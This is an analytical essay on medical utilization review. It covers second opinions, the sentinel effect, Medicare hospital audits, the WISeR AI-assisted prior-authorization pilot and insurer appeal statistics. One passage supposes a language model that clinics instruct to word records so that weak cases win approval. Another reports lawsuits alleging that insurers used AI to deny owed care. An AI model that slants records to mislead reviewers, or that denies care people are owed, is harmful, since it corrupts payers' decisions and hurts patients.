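McCarthy's figures are therefore compatible with a moderate sentinel effect or with none. A negative d would mean that surgery fell by less than the consultants' advice should have reduced it. That could happen if surgery was otherwise increasing, or if some of the patients who took the advice would not have had the operation even without it.

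If about 15 percent of the patients would have gone without surgery anyway, as McCarthy's earlier results suggest, the consultants' advice explains a fall of between 8.5 and 13.8 percent. Deterrence could then explain slightly more of the total fall, but the advice could still explain most of it.

His comparison of claims before and after a program started could understate or overstate the programs' effect. According to a table he gave the committee, the national rate of inpatient operations rose by 93 percent between 1971 and 1982. The programs did more than the fall in claims suggests if surgery at these companies would have risen too without them, but less if companies started them after years of unusually high claims.

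Senator Heinz told the same hearing that rates for certain operations had fallen by as much as 60 percent in private programs. The consultants' advice could not explain a fall that large unless they opposed at least 60 percent of the recommended operations. However, this was the largest fall among many programs and operations, so it is weak evidence of the typical fall.

### Massachusetts and Saskatchewan

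The Medicaid program in Massachusetts offers better evidence of deterrence. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, Abt Associates estimated that the program reduced the number of operations by 20 percent. Consultants did not confirm 14.5 percent of recommendations, and about half of those patients had surgery anyway, so the advice accounts for a fall of about 7 percent. The formula gives a d of about 14 percent, which would mean that surgeons stopped making one in seven of their recommendations.

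Some of that 14 percent may reflect patients' decisions. If a third of the 23 percent of Boston patients who skipped the second opinion gave up their operation because of the extra appointment, that alone would reduce surgery by 7 or 8 percent. Martin and colleagues (1982) also studied surgery rates before and after the Massachusetts program began, but Abt examined the same program, so the two studies are not independent tests.

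Later results from the states were less consistent. Colorado's evaluators found lower rates of two operations among people covered by a second opinion program than among people without one. Insurers covering more than 47 million people told the HHS inspector general's staff that the large early savings were no longer possible, because consultants now usually confirmed recommendations. When Michigan ended its program, the state thought its doctors had become used to review and changed how they practiced.

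If Michigan was right, the sentinel effect can make a program look useless. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 recommendations are doubtful and that surgeons stop making 120 of them. Consultants then see the other 880 patients and confirm nearly all of the recommendations, because only 30 are doubtful. An evaluator might conclude that the consultations are a waste of money, although the prospect of them prevented 120 operations. But a high confirmation rate could also mean that consultants had become less critical. Michigan's decision also didn't show what surgeons do when review stops, because the state moved the same operations into its review of hospital admissions.

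In the 1970s, a medical committee in Saskatchewan, Canada, began monitoring why gynecologists performed hysterectomies. McCarthy told the Senate committee that the number of operations dropped by more than half, but the study he was citing, Dyck and colleagues (1977), reported a drop of 32.8 percent. The Saskatchewan committee reviewed operations that gynecologists had already performed, so no consultant was advising patients to decline them. In the formula, nf is therefore zero and d accounts for the whole drop.

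Review may not have caused all of the decline in hysterectomies, because a committee on unnecessary hysterectomies also attracts attention. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, newspapers and broadcasters ran a campaign from February to October 1984 about how often women had hysterectomies and when they needed them. *Effect of information campaign by the mass media on hysterectomy rates* (1988) reports that the rate fell by 25.8 percent after the campaign began and during the following year. It rose by 1 percent in the canton of Bern, which had no campaign. The decline in Ticino started two months after the campaign did, and it was larger in non-teaching hospitals (31.9 percent) than in teaching hospitals (18.1 percent).

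Ticino's campaign had nearly as large an effect as Saskatchewan's committee, without anyone checking individual cases. Women may have asked more questions, or gynecologists may have become more cautious because the public was watching. Either could also have happened in Saskatchewan. Researchers need to compare similar doctors working at the same time with and without review, preferably assigned at random, to separate the effect of review from those of publicity and general trends.

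### A randomized trial of second opinions

*A successful program to lower cesarean-section rates* (1988) describes an inner-city hospital that tried to reduce cesarean sections by requiring a second opinion, setting criteria for the four most common reasons for the operation, and reviewing each doctor's rate. Doctors took part voluntarily and faced no sanctions. Cesareans fell by about a third, from 17.5 percent of deliveries in 1985 to 11.5 percent in 1987.

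That result could have come from any part of the program, or from a change in the hospital's patients. The share of babies with a low Apgar score (a quick rating of a newborn's condition) five minutes after birth also rose, from 3 to 4.9 percent. Death rates among babies did not change significantly. The doctors who ran the program concluded that it had done no harm, but the rise in low Apgar scores casts some doubt on that conclusion.

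*Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004) reported a much larger randomized trial of the idea. The researchers recruited 36 hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico, matched them in pairs, and randomly chose one hospital in each pair to require second opinions. Thirty-four hospitals completed the trial, with 149,276 deliveries. The researchers hoped to reduce the cesarean rate by 25 percent.

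Under the policy London describes in *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections*, a doctor who decided on a non-emergency cesarean had to consult another doctor of equal or higher clinical status. The consultant applied written guidelines and discussed the case, but the first doctor made the final decision. The researchers compared the six months before the policy began with the six months after, in both groups of hospitals.

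The cesarean rate fell by 7.3 percent relative to the hospitals without the policy, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 14.5 percent. The policy probably had some effect, but it may have been tiny and was almost certainly well below 25 percent. *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, a review of such research, gives the difference as 1.9 percentage points. The reduction came from cesareans that doctors decided on during labor, which fell by 12.6 percent, while planned cesareans did not fall.

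Althabe and colleagues found no measurable harm. Changes in stillbirths, newborn deaths, maternal deaths and intensive care admissions were similar in the two groups, and so was women's satisfaction with their care. Deaths are rare, so even a trial of this size could have missed a small increase.

Most of the reduction in cesareans seems to have come before any consultant gave an opinion. London reports that doctors obtained second opinions for 88 percent of non-emergency cesareans. Consultants agreed with 96 percent of the decisions to operate, and the first doctor changed the decision in only 2 percent of cases. Hospitals with the policy started with 260 cesareans per 1,000 births. A 7.3 percent reduction is 19 fewer per 1,000 births, and consultations would have prevented about 5 of those. Doctors who expected to consult a colleague may have decided against the other 14 themselves.

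This makes d about 5 percent in the formula, but the confidence interval for the total reduction is so wide that d could be from zero to about 13 percent. The hospitals with the policy had also started with a higher rate of cesareans during labor (17 percent of deliveries, compared with 15 percent), so part of their larger fall may have been a return toward the average.

The guidelines may also explain part of the effect. All the hospitals received information on when a cesarean is appropriate, but only those with the second-opinion policy received flowcharts for making the decision. In *Brazilian doctors' perspective on the second opinion strategy before a C-section*, Osis, Cecatti and colleagues surveyed 142 doctors at the Brazilian hospitals in the trial. Of the doctors who had used the policy and thought it effective, 54 percent named the written protocol as its most effective part, and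 29 percent named the consultant.

### Why the effect was small

The consultants agreed with the doctors they advised 96 percent of the time, so they could not change many decisions, and doctors who expected agreement had little to fear from review. The consultants practiced in the same hospitals as these doctors and probably shared many of their habits. The doctors could also ignore the advice, and payment did not depend on what the consultants advised.

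Many of the hospitals without the policy may already have had something like it. Some doctors at those hospitals doubted that mandatory second opinions would help. When Osis and colleagues asked them why, almost half said they already made such decisions with other doctors. Women's reports support this. According to London, similar proportions of women in the two groups were told, or saw, that their doctor had consulted another doctor. The trial may therefore have measured the effect of making an existing custom compulsory. Introducing second opinions where doctors decide alone could have a larger effect.

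Almost all the hospitals were also public or nonprofit, and private hospitals in Brazil have much higher cesarean rates. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, 87 percent of the doctors cited convenient scheduling as a reason for the rise in cesareans, and 33 percent cited economic advantages. A doctor paid for each delivery gains more from an hour of surgery than from a long labor, so the trial mostly left out the doctors with the strongest reasons to operate unnecessarily.

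Second opinions might not have worked better on those doctors. At hospitals that had used the policy, 64 percent of the doctors surveyed thought it would not be feasible in private hospitals. The most common reason they gave was that private doctors do not accept having their decisions questioned. Some also said that there were "other interests at stake" besides the best way to end a pregnancy. A reviewer without those interests could be most useful in private hospitals, where doctors would also resist review the most.

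### What hospitals did when auditors came

Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied Medicare's audits of hospital admissions. In 2011 Medicare directed four private firms, called recovery audit contractors, to look for unnecessary admissions among claims it had already paid. A firm's software picked out suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then read the patient's records. If the firm decided the patient had not needed to be admitted, Medicare took the payment back from the hospital. The firm kept 9 to 12.5 percent of the money recovered after appeals.

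The auditors targeted suspicious claims, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. But each firm covered its own group of states, and some audited much more than others. Shi therefore compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of the boundaries between firms. One hospital in Oklahoma had 1.44 percent of its admissions audited, while nearby hospitals in Kansas averaged 5.42 percent. To separate a firm's aggressiveness from problems at the hospital itself, Shi estimated each hospital's exposure to audits from how often the same firm audited other hospitals in the state.

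Where firms audited one more admission in every hundred in 2011, hospitals had cut admissions by about 1.9 percent by 2012. Hospitals therefore gave up more admissions than the number of extra audits, and auditors would not have rejected every admission they audited. Stays of two days or less, which Medicare suspected most, fell by 4.6 percent, while longer stays did not fall significantly. These estimates are imprecise, and they include the effects of later audits as well as those in 2011. Over the five years from 2011, total admissions fell by an average of 1.5 percent, which was not statistically significant.

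Shi could separate deterrence from the auditors' own decisions because the data included how much money the auditors recovered. Deterred admissions accounted for 89 percent of Medicare's savings, and recovered payments for the other 11 percent. Medicare later returned much of the recovered money in a settlement over hospitals' appeals. Even if it had kept all the money, deterrence would have accounted for 72 percent. This is much stronger evidence of a sentinel effect than McCarthy's. Part of the reason may be that an auditor could take away the hospital's payment, while most second opinion programs paid for the operation even if the second doctor advised against it.

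That share can't be applied directly to prior authorization or second opinions. Auditors examined at most about 4 percent of admissions, so they could recover only a little money directly, while every hospital could respond to the risk of an audit. Reviewers who check every case before treatment have far more chances to intervene directly.

### Stricter doctors and better-informed doctors

A doctor facing review can respond by becoming more reluctant to treat, or by taking more care to find out who needs treatment. Shi's model of a hospital shows the difference. The hospital cannot observe a patient's true benefit from admission, x, but sees a signal of it, y = x + ε, where ε is random error. It admits the patient if y is at least some threshold τ. When audits become more frequent, admitting a patient with little to gain becomes more expensive, so the hospital raises τ.

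A higher threshold keeps out more patients who do not need a bed, but also some who do need one and whose signal happened to be low. Reducing the error ε would make both unnecessary admissions and mistaken refusals less common. Audits also give hospitals a reason to pay for that reduction, because a hospital that judges patients more accurately loses less money to auditors.

Shi found signs of both responses. Hospitals facing one more audit per hundred admissions were 2.2 percentage points more likely to install or upgrade software that checks a patient's electronic record against the payer's rules while the doctor is deciding. In 2010, 59 percent had such software. But planned admissions also fell, and the software is less likely to explain that because it is designed for quick decisions in the emergency department. Hospitals may have adopted stricter policies for them.

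Admissions took about two years to fall fully, whereas research on Medicare fraud crackdowns has found that spending drops almost at once. This suggests that hospitals made some unnecessary admissions without knowing they were unnecessary, since a hospital can stop a deliberate practice faster than it can improve its judgment. Admissions stayed lower after Medicare cut back the audits in 2014. Hospitals may have kept using the new software they had adopted in response to the audits, but they also had reason to stay careful, because auditors could look back three years and Medicare had described the pause as temporary.

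### Care that moves elsewhere

Use of a reviewed service may fall without patients receiving less care. From 2013, Medicare presumed that a hospital stay was necessary if it lasted past two midnights after the patient arrived, and barred the audit contractors from questioning it. Patients who reached the emergency department at 11:30 p.m. were therefore more likely to have a stay that was protected from audit than those who arrived an hour later. Shi compared patients who arrived at Florida hospitals in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after, using data from before and after the rule took effect.

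Under the rule, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the patients who arrived after midnight and 0.7 points more likely to place them under observation, an outpatient status in which the patient stays in the hospital while doctors decide what to do. The share of patients sent home did not change. Hospitals that responded to the rule had fewer admissions, but the patients they did not admit still occupied beds, and Medicare pays for observation too. Any estimate of the savings has to subtract that cost.

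The patients do not seem to have been harmed. Those who arrived after midnight were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even among patients of moderate severity, whose chance of admission fell by up to 25 percent. This is reassuring about the choice between admission and observation, but it is much weaker evidence about sending patients home, because hospitals did not do that more often.

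Employers in some places saw a similar shift when utilization review reduced their hospital bills. The Employee Benefit Research Institute's *Issues in Health Care Cost Management* (1991) reports that Houston employers whose plans had review paid significantly less for inpatient care but more for outpatient care. In Los Angeles, plans with review had lower outpatient and total charges. Reviewers often wanted care moved out of the hospital, so higher outpatient spending does not mean that doctors were evading review. But a payer who counts only hospital days will overestimate the savings in a place like Houston.

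The cesarean trial was partly protected from this problem because the researchers measured the overall cesarean rate. The policy did not apply to emergencies, so a doctor could have avoided it by calling a case an emergency, but relabeling an operation would not have reduced the overall rate.

### Changing what the reviewer reads

Doctors can also keep the plan of care but change how they describe the patient. Wynia and colleagues (2000) asked 720 American doctors whether they had exaggerated the severity of a patient's condition, changed a billing diagnosis, or reported symptoms the patient did not have in order to get care covered. Thirty-nine percent said they had used at least one of these tactics sometimes or more often in the previous year. Some doctors probably would not admit this even in a survey, so the true share may be higher. The figure does not measure the proportion of requests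 that were false, which could be small.

The doctors were trying to get coverage for care they thought the patient needed. An exaggerated report may get a patient needed care that the reviewer would have wrongly denied, or it may get an unnecessary treatment approved. Either way, it makes the payer's records less reliable. If the payer suspects exaggeration and applies a stricter standard, patients whose doctors report honestly are at a disadvantage.

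How easily a doctor can slant a report depends on what the reviewer sees. A second surgeon who examines the patient can check whether a knee really locks, but a reviewer with only a form and the doctor's notes has to rely on the doctor's account. Some facts are also harder to falsify than others. Shi looked for hospitals that recorded false arrival times to escape audits, and found no increase in recorded arrivals just before midnight after the rule changed. Staff record the time as soon as the patient walks in, and to cheat they would have had to record an earlier one. Patients who arrived after midnight also did not have more charges, diagnoses or procedures, which suggests that hospitals were not prolonging stays to reach a second midnight.

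It can be hard to tell better care from better paperwork. Software that compares a record with the payer's rules can warn a doctor that a patient does not need to be admitted. It can also show which missing detail would get the admission paid for, and one vendor advertised its product as a way to "prevent claim denials." Either use could explain why hospitals that already had such software in 2010 lost fewer of their audits. Hospitals with the software also reduced admissions most under the two-midnight rule, which suggests that they did not use it only to improve their records. It is similarly unclear whether WISeR's fading effect on injections reflects changes in care or in paperwork.

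Language models make the paperwork even easier, because they can draft a request or an appeal from the patient's record and match its wording to the payer's criteria. This matters most for the requests that doctors now abandon, which probably account for most of the fall in the use of restricted drugs. If drafting a request took almost no effort, doctors would ask for these drugs more often, both for patients who badly need them and for patients who would do as well on something cheaper. To screen requests, the payer would then have to rely more on the answers to its questions and less on the burden of asking.

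Those answers are useful only if they are true. A model that finds a forgotten record of a failed treatment helps the reviewer reach the right decision. But if a clinic instructs the model to write whatever is most likely to win approval, it could make weak and strong cases look alike, even without inventing a symptom. Payers could respond by asking for evidence that is harder to reword, such as the scan itself or the pharmacy's record of drugs the patient has already tried.

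## Whom the reviewer serves, and who corrects the reviewer

A reviewer who will not be paid for the operation still has an employer, an income and colleagues, and any of these can give the reviewer a reason to prefer one answer. The table compares four kinds of reviewer.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer gains from a "no" | Likely bias | Who can correct the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant on a flat fee, barred from operating | Nothing | Toward agreeing with a colleague | The patient, who can ignore the advice or ask a third doctor |
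| Insurer's employee | Nothing directly, but the employer keeps what it does not spend | Toward refusing expensive care | The insurer on appeal, then an outside reviewer |
| Contractor paid by averted spending | A share of the savings if the refusal stands | Toward refusal | The doctor by resubmitting, the payer by auditing, and Medicare's appeal system |
| Outside appeal body | Nothing | None from money, but it hears only about refusals | A judge |

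A consultant paid a flat fee has the least financial interest in the answer. But the fee is the same for a hurried examination as for a careful one, and the consultant may dislike contradicting a surgeon who works in the same town.

A nurse or doctor who reviews cases for an insurer may earn a salary that does not depend on any one case, but the insurer writes the criteria and decides how long a review should take. Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care. The insurer also has reasons to limit denials, since members can leave and Medicare publishes star ratings of the plans.

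Some insurers hire contractors to do this work. In June 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General published a study of 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the reviews themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. NaviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, itself a large Medicare Advantage insurer. Denial rates therefore varied among contractors, but this does not prove that ownership matters, because the patients may have differed.

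Denial rates are a poor guide to a reviewer's motives. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF, puts the denial rate in Medicare Advantage at 7.7 percent. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9 percent of the much smaller number of requests it received in 2024, although it pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. Its rate was probably higher because it required approval for only a few services, which it already suspected were overused. Denial rates can also mislead when comparing insurers. Elevance denied 4.2 percent of requests and UnitedHealth 12.8 percent, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

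### How WISeR's contractors earn their money

WISeR pays its contractors a share of the spending they prevent. The hospital auditors Shi studied also worked on commission, but a WISeR contractor can refuse a request before the patient is treated.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) sets out the formula. CMS counts the denied requests that never led to a paid claim and multiplies them by the average amount that Medicare paid for such claims in the region over the previous 12 months. It then subtracts the percentage of claims that its regular contractors used to deny anyway, and pays the company a share of what remains:

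payment = share × standing denials × average past payment × (1 − old denial rate) × quality adjustment

For example, a company might deny 100 requests for a procedure that costs Medicare $2,000. Doctors resubmit 25 of them successfully and win 5 more on appeal, which leaves 70 denials. If the regular contractors used to deny 3 percent of such claims, the savings are 97 percent of $140,000, or $135,800. With a hypothetical 10 percent share, the company would earn $13,580. It would earn nothing for the requests it approved, although it also spends money reviewing them.

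Several rules protect patients and doctors from a company that denies too many requests. The company must have a clinician review every denial. It must also review resubmissions at its own expense, since CMS pays it only once for the same patient, service and doctor within 120 days. CMS can hold back that payment for up to a year if the doctor resubmits, and takes it back if the doctor performs the procedure despite the denial and wins an appeal over the claim. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company that makes too many mistakes.

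These rules do little for a patient who gives up. The formula does not distinguish a patient who did not need the injection from one who needed it but never contested the denial. Appealing is also difficult, because the doctor must first perform the procedure with no assurance of payment, and the patient must risk the bill. Doctors can resubmit without taking that risk, so resubmission probably protects more patients than appeals do.

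Audits could catch the errors that nobody contests, but the regular penalty for a poor score is small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), an article on those records, reports that a low quality score reduces a company's payment by 5 to 10 percent. With a 10 percent cut, the company in the example would need 78 standing denials to earn what 70 earned before, so eight more wrong denials that went unchallenged would make up for the largest quality penalty. The threat of losing the contract is a stronger deterrent, if the company believes that CMS will carry it out.

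Under the payment formula, when a doctor decides not to request a doubtful procedure, Medicare saves the money but the company earns nothing, because there is no request to deny. If the doctors it reviews all learned the rules perfectly, the company would have no income from the pilot. CMS expects the companies to help educate doctors, but the formula gives them little reason to do it well.

### What the released records show

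The pilot began badly. The companies had three days to decide a request, but EFF found a status report mentioning one still unanswered after 83 days. According to Hanson, CMS told Genzeon, the contractor in New Jersey, on February 6 that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Three weeks later, CMS wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters.

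In March, CMS told Virtix Health, the Washington State contractor, that doctors had complained about blank or incomplete letters and that its "denial patterns" raised questions. CMS gave its harshest warning to Innovaccer, which reviews requests in Ohio. Innovaccer had missed the deadline for opening its online portal and then a one-month extension, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

The warnings continued after the first quarter. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that CMS required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its failure to meet the three-day limit.

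Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and told CMS that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, but denied that these had affected its clinical reviews. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) quotes a statement in which Virtix acknowledged difficulties but called them a natural part of a pilot.

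A rushed start seems to explain the delays better than the payment formula does, since a company earns nothing from a request it has not answered. CMS announced the pilot only six months before it began. According to EFF, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready, even though this meant giving up income.

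Denials, however, do earn money. EFF reports that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. Virtix's denial rate was more than twice traditional Medicare's rate for other services in 2024. Virtix may have refused too much, Washington doctors may have sent incomplete records while they learned the new forms, or many of the procedures may have fallen outside Medicare's rules. Only someone who reads the case files can tell these explanations apart. It would also help if regular contractors, whose costs Medicare reimburses, decided a random sample of the same requests without seeing the company's answers.

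Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that when he arrived in February, he learned the injection now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again a month or so later. The clinic then asked him to come back just to complete a form about how he felt, and he did not go. In Ohio, doctors who answered a feedback form described patients crying in pain while they waited. Doctors with a complaint are more likely to fill in such a form, so the responses don't show how common these cases were.

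A survey of 16 Washington hospitals gives somewhat broader evidence. Hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks for approval alone. The state hospital association ran the survey, and the office of Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published it in a report attacking the pilot. Cantwell opposes the program, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. The underlying dates would therefore help verify the survey, though CMS's own letters confirm that serious delays occurred.

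### The agency's defense and the vote in the Senate

CMS answers that the pilot changes the timing of coverage checks, not the coverage rules. It excluded emergency care and services that would be dangerous to delay from the pilot. It also argues that unnecessary procedures can cause patients pain, bleeding or infection for no benefit. In its request for applications, CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022.

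This is a good case for checking the procedures but a weaker one for paying the reviewer a commission on denials, because Medicare could have used the same software, clinicians and rules under a contract that covered the cost of the work. A commission does give the company a reason to look hard for waste, which a contractor on a fixed budget may lack. CMS says the payment method is part of what it is testing, but all six companies are paid this way, so a comparison with other states will measure the combined effect of review and commission. The first study found that use of the listed services fell, but it did not show whether patients had needed them.

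The pilot has also become a partisan issue. The health department argued that the notice creating WISeR was only guidance, but in May 2026 GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that it was a rule the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent rule, and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed cancelling this one.

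On July 16 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up Wyden's resolution. The vote followed party lines, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. A month earlier, though, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding. Hanson reports that the bill stalled and that Congress instead passed a temporary spending law, which leaves the pilot running and expires on December 11, 2026.

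### From a denial to an outside reviewer

Patients with private coverage can contest a refusal before they have the treatment. For example, if a woman is in the hospital with a broken hip and her Medicare Advantage plan refuses to cover the skilled nursing facility her doctors recommend, she can contest that decision before she is transferred.

The patient or her doctor first asks the plan to reconsider, and can add records that were missing from the request. If the appeal depends on medical necessity, a doctor who took no part in the refusal must decide it. If waiting could endanger her health or recovery, the plan must answer within 72 hours.

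If the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an independent review entity, an outside body under contract to Medicare, even if the patient doesn't ask. The entity can order the plan to cover the care. If it upholds the refusal, the patient can appeal to an administrative law judge when enough money is at stake, then to the Medicare Appeals Council, and finally to a federal court. Few people who need a nursing bed within a week can wait for a judge's decision.

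KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) explains that patients don't automatically get an outside medical review in private Medicaid plans or in the Marketplace plans that people buy under the Affordable Care Act. A Marketplace patient who loses the internal appeal can request one, and the insurer must accept the result.

Even a successful appeal takes time. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five or six days on average. The patient often spends those days in the hospital, and many plans charge members for each day there.

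Appeals also correct only wrongful denials. A patient wrongly denied an operation has a reason to complain, but a patient who wrongly gets one usually doesn't know it, and the surgeon will not appeal an approval. To find these mistakes, a payer has to audit approvals as well.

### Why reversals do not give the error rate

In 2024, according to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the denials under appeal. That reversal rate can't be applied to all denials, because the appealed ones are not a random sample. They may involve stronger cases, more determined doctors or better records.

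If a is the share of denials that patients appeal, v the share of those that insurers reverse, and u the share of the other denials that insurers would have reversed if asked, then:

share of all denials that would not survive an appeal = av + (1 − a)u

In 2024, 9.3 percent of denials were overturned on appeal and 88.5 percent were never appealed. Nobody knows what share of the unappealed denials would have been overturned if patients had appealed them. If none would have been, the overturned share of all denials would still be 9.3 percent. If 5 percent would have been, it would be about 14 percent, and if patients who did not appeal had cases as good as those who did, it would be 80.7 percent.

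Care after a hospital stay shows how misleading the reversal rate can be. The figures for particular services come from the inspector general's June 2024 study and its companion, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The denial and appeal rates are those KFF reports. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Service | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed |
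|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Insurers reversed 95 percent of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals. But patients appealed the long-term care hospital denials twice as often, so insurers reversed a similar share of all denials for both services. Per 100 requests, they denied and later allowed about 8 stays in long-term care hospitals and only 2 in skilled nursing facilities.

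Not every reversal corrects a mistake, since the doctor may have added a missing record. An insurer may also give in because an upheld denial goes to an independent body, and losing there lowers the plan's star rating. KFF points out that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to reverse those it gets. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing facility denials, which is consistent with either frequent mistakes or a habit of giving in on appeal.

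The newest figures are consistent with this explanation. KFF found that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, where outside review is automatic, but 47 percent in Medicaid plans and 43 percent in Marketplace plans, where it is not. They had denied 12 percent of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14 percent in Medicaid plans and 18 percent in Marketplace plans. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review their own denials more carefully on appeal, which would be the sentinel effect acting on the reviewers. But the markets also cover different people and services, so the comparison is only suggestive.

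The way to measure false rejections is to have independent experts review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general did this for a 2022 report, using denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the denials that patients appealed. The two figures measure slightly different things, because an appeal can bring in new evidence, but the sample better shows what happened to the typical refused patient. However, the sample is seven years old, and insurers have since changed both their software and the services they review.

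An error rate of 13 percent among denials would still matter a great deal to the patients involved. The later studies also suggest that some insurers do much worse than others. Denial rates for skilled nursing facilities ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. For long-term care hospitals, MedCity News' *OIG* (2026) reports denial rates of 80 percent at CVS Health, 72 percent at Humana and 71 percent at UnitedHealth, compared with 42 percent at the other insurers. Since 2024 all of them have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Differences between their patients could explain part of the spread, but probably not all of it.

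Most patients never appeal. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, notes that the written materials can require the reading level of a first-year college student, and that small rural practices have few staff to help. The value of u could be high if the patients least able to appeal are also the sickest, or low if patients mostly drop appeals because they accept the insurer's reasons.

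### Rules on AI in denials

Under guidance CMS issued in February 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers may use algorithms, including AI, to help make a coverage decision but must base it on the patient's own circumstances. Federal rules also require a doctor or another qualified professional to review any denial for lack of medical necessity. A California law that took effect in January 2025 likewise reserves such denials for licensed clinicians.

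Under these rules, software may approve a request by itself but needs a person's agreement to refuse one. This makes sense if wrongly refusing a request does more harm than wrongly approving one. The rules also make approval less work for the reviewer than denial, which slightly offsets the incentive to deny in WISeR's payment formula.

A clinician's signature is a weak safeguard if the clinician just accepts what the software recommends. EFF cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. The clinician also works for the company whose income depends on the decision. If clinicians rarely overrule the software, it may be very accurate or they may not be checking it, just as two surgeons who agree may both be right or may both be making the same mistake. To find out whether the software is accurate, an auditor could have other clinicians judge a sample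 of the cases without seeing its recommendations.

Ziegler (2026), in *AI-Generated Denials*, describes proposed class actions by patients against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna. One patient in the UnitedHealth case owed more than $16,000 for care the insurer would not cover. The suit against Humana alleges that the company used AI to refuse elderly patients care that their Medicare Advantage plans owed them. These are the plaintiffs' claims, not court findings.

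### What insurers, doctors and patients say

Insurers argue that somebody has to check expensive care. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 per stay in a long-term care hospital in 2023, $24,000 in inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility, so a recommendation for the wrong setting can waste a lot of money. AHIP, the insurers' association, told MedCity News that the inspector general had ignored wide differences in the cost and quality of such care. CMS cites a study in which Medicare Advantage members received 9.2 percent fewer low-value services than people in traditional Medicare. Decisions are also usually quick, with the median standard request taking about a day in 2025.

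Better Medicare Alliance, which promotes Medicare Advantage, objected that the inspector general's data were from 2024. It said health plans had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations. If the plans dropped requirements that had rarely changed a decision, they would reduce paperwork but affect few denials.

Doctors and patients emphasize the cases where the check goes wrong. The American Medical Association argues in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that denials keep patients from getting necessary care in time. In a patient survey described by POZ, a health magazine, 41 percent of people who had been denied prior authorization said the denial delayed their care, and more than a quarter said their health problem got worse. Patients know whether they waited, but without a doctor's expertise they are less able to judge whether the treatment would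 have helped.

Insurers and care providers both publish figures that support their own financial interests. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, says in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that it and its partners asked the inspector general to examine these denials. That explains why the study looked at nursing facilities and rehabilitation, where a problem was most likely to turn up, and is a reason not to apply the results to all care. The request does not make the counts wrong, because the inspector general gathered them from the insurers.

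Better data would make it harder for either side to cite figures selectively. Medicare Advantage insurers do not yet have to report denials by type of service. CMS began a pilot collection of such data in 2026 and expects to require it from all plans in 2027. The inspector general also wants CMS to collect data on each request, including which contractor decided it, but CMS has neither accepted nor rejected that recommendation.

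## What review saves and what it costs

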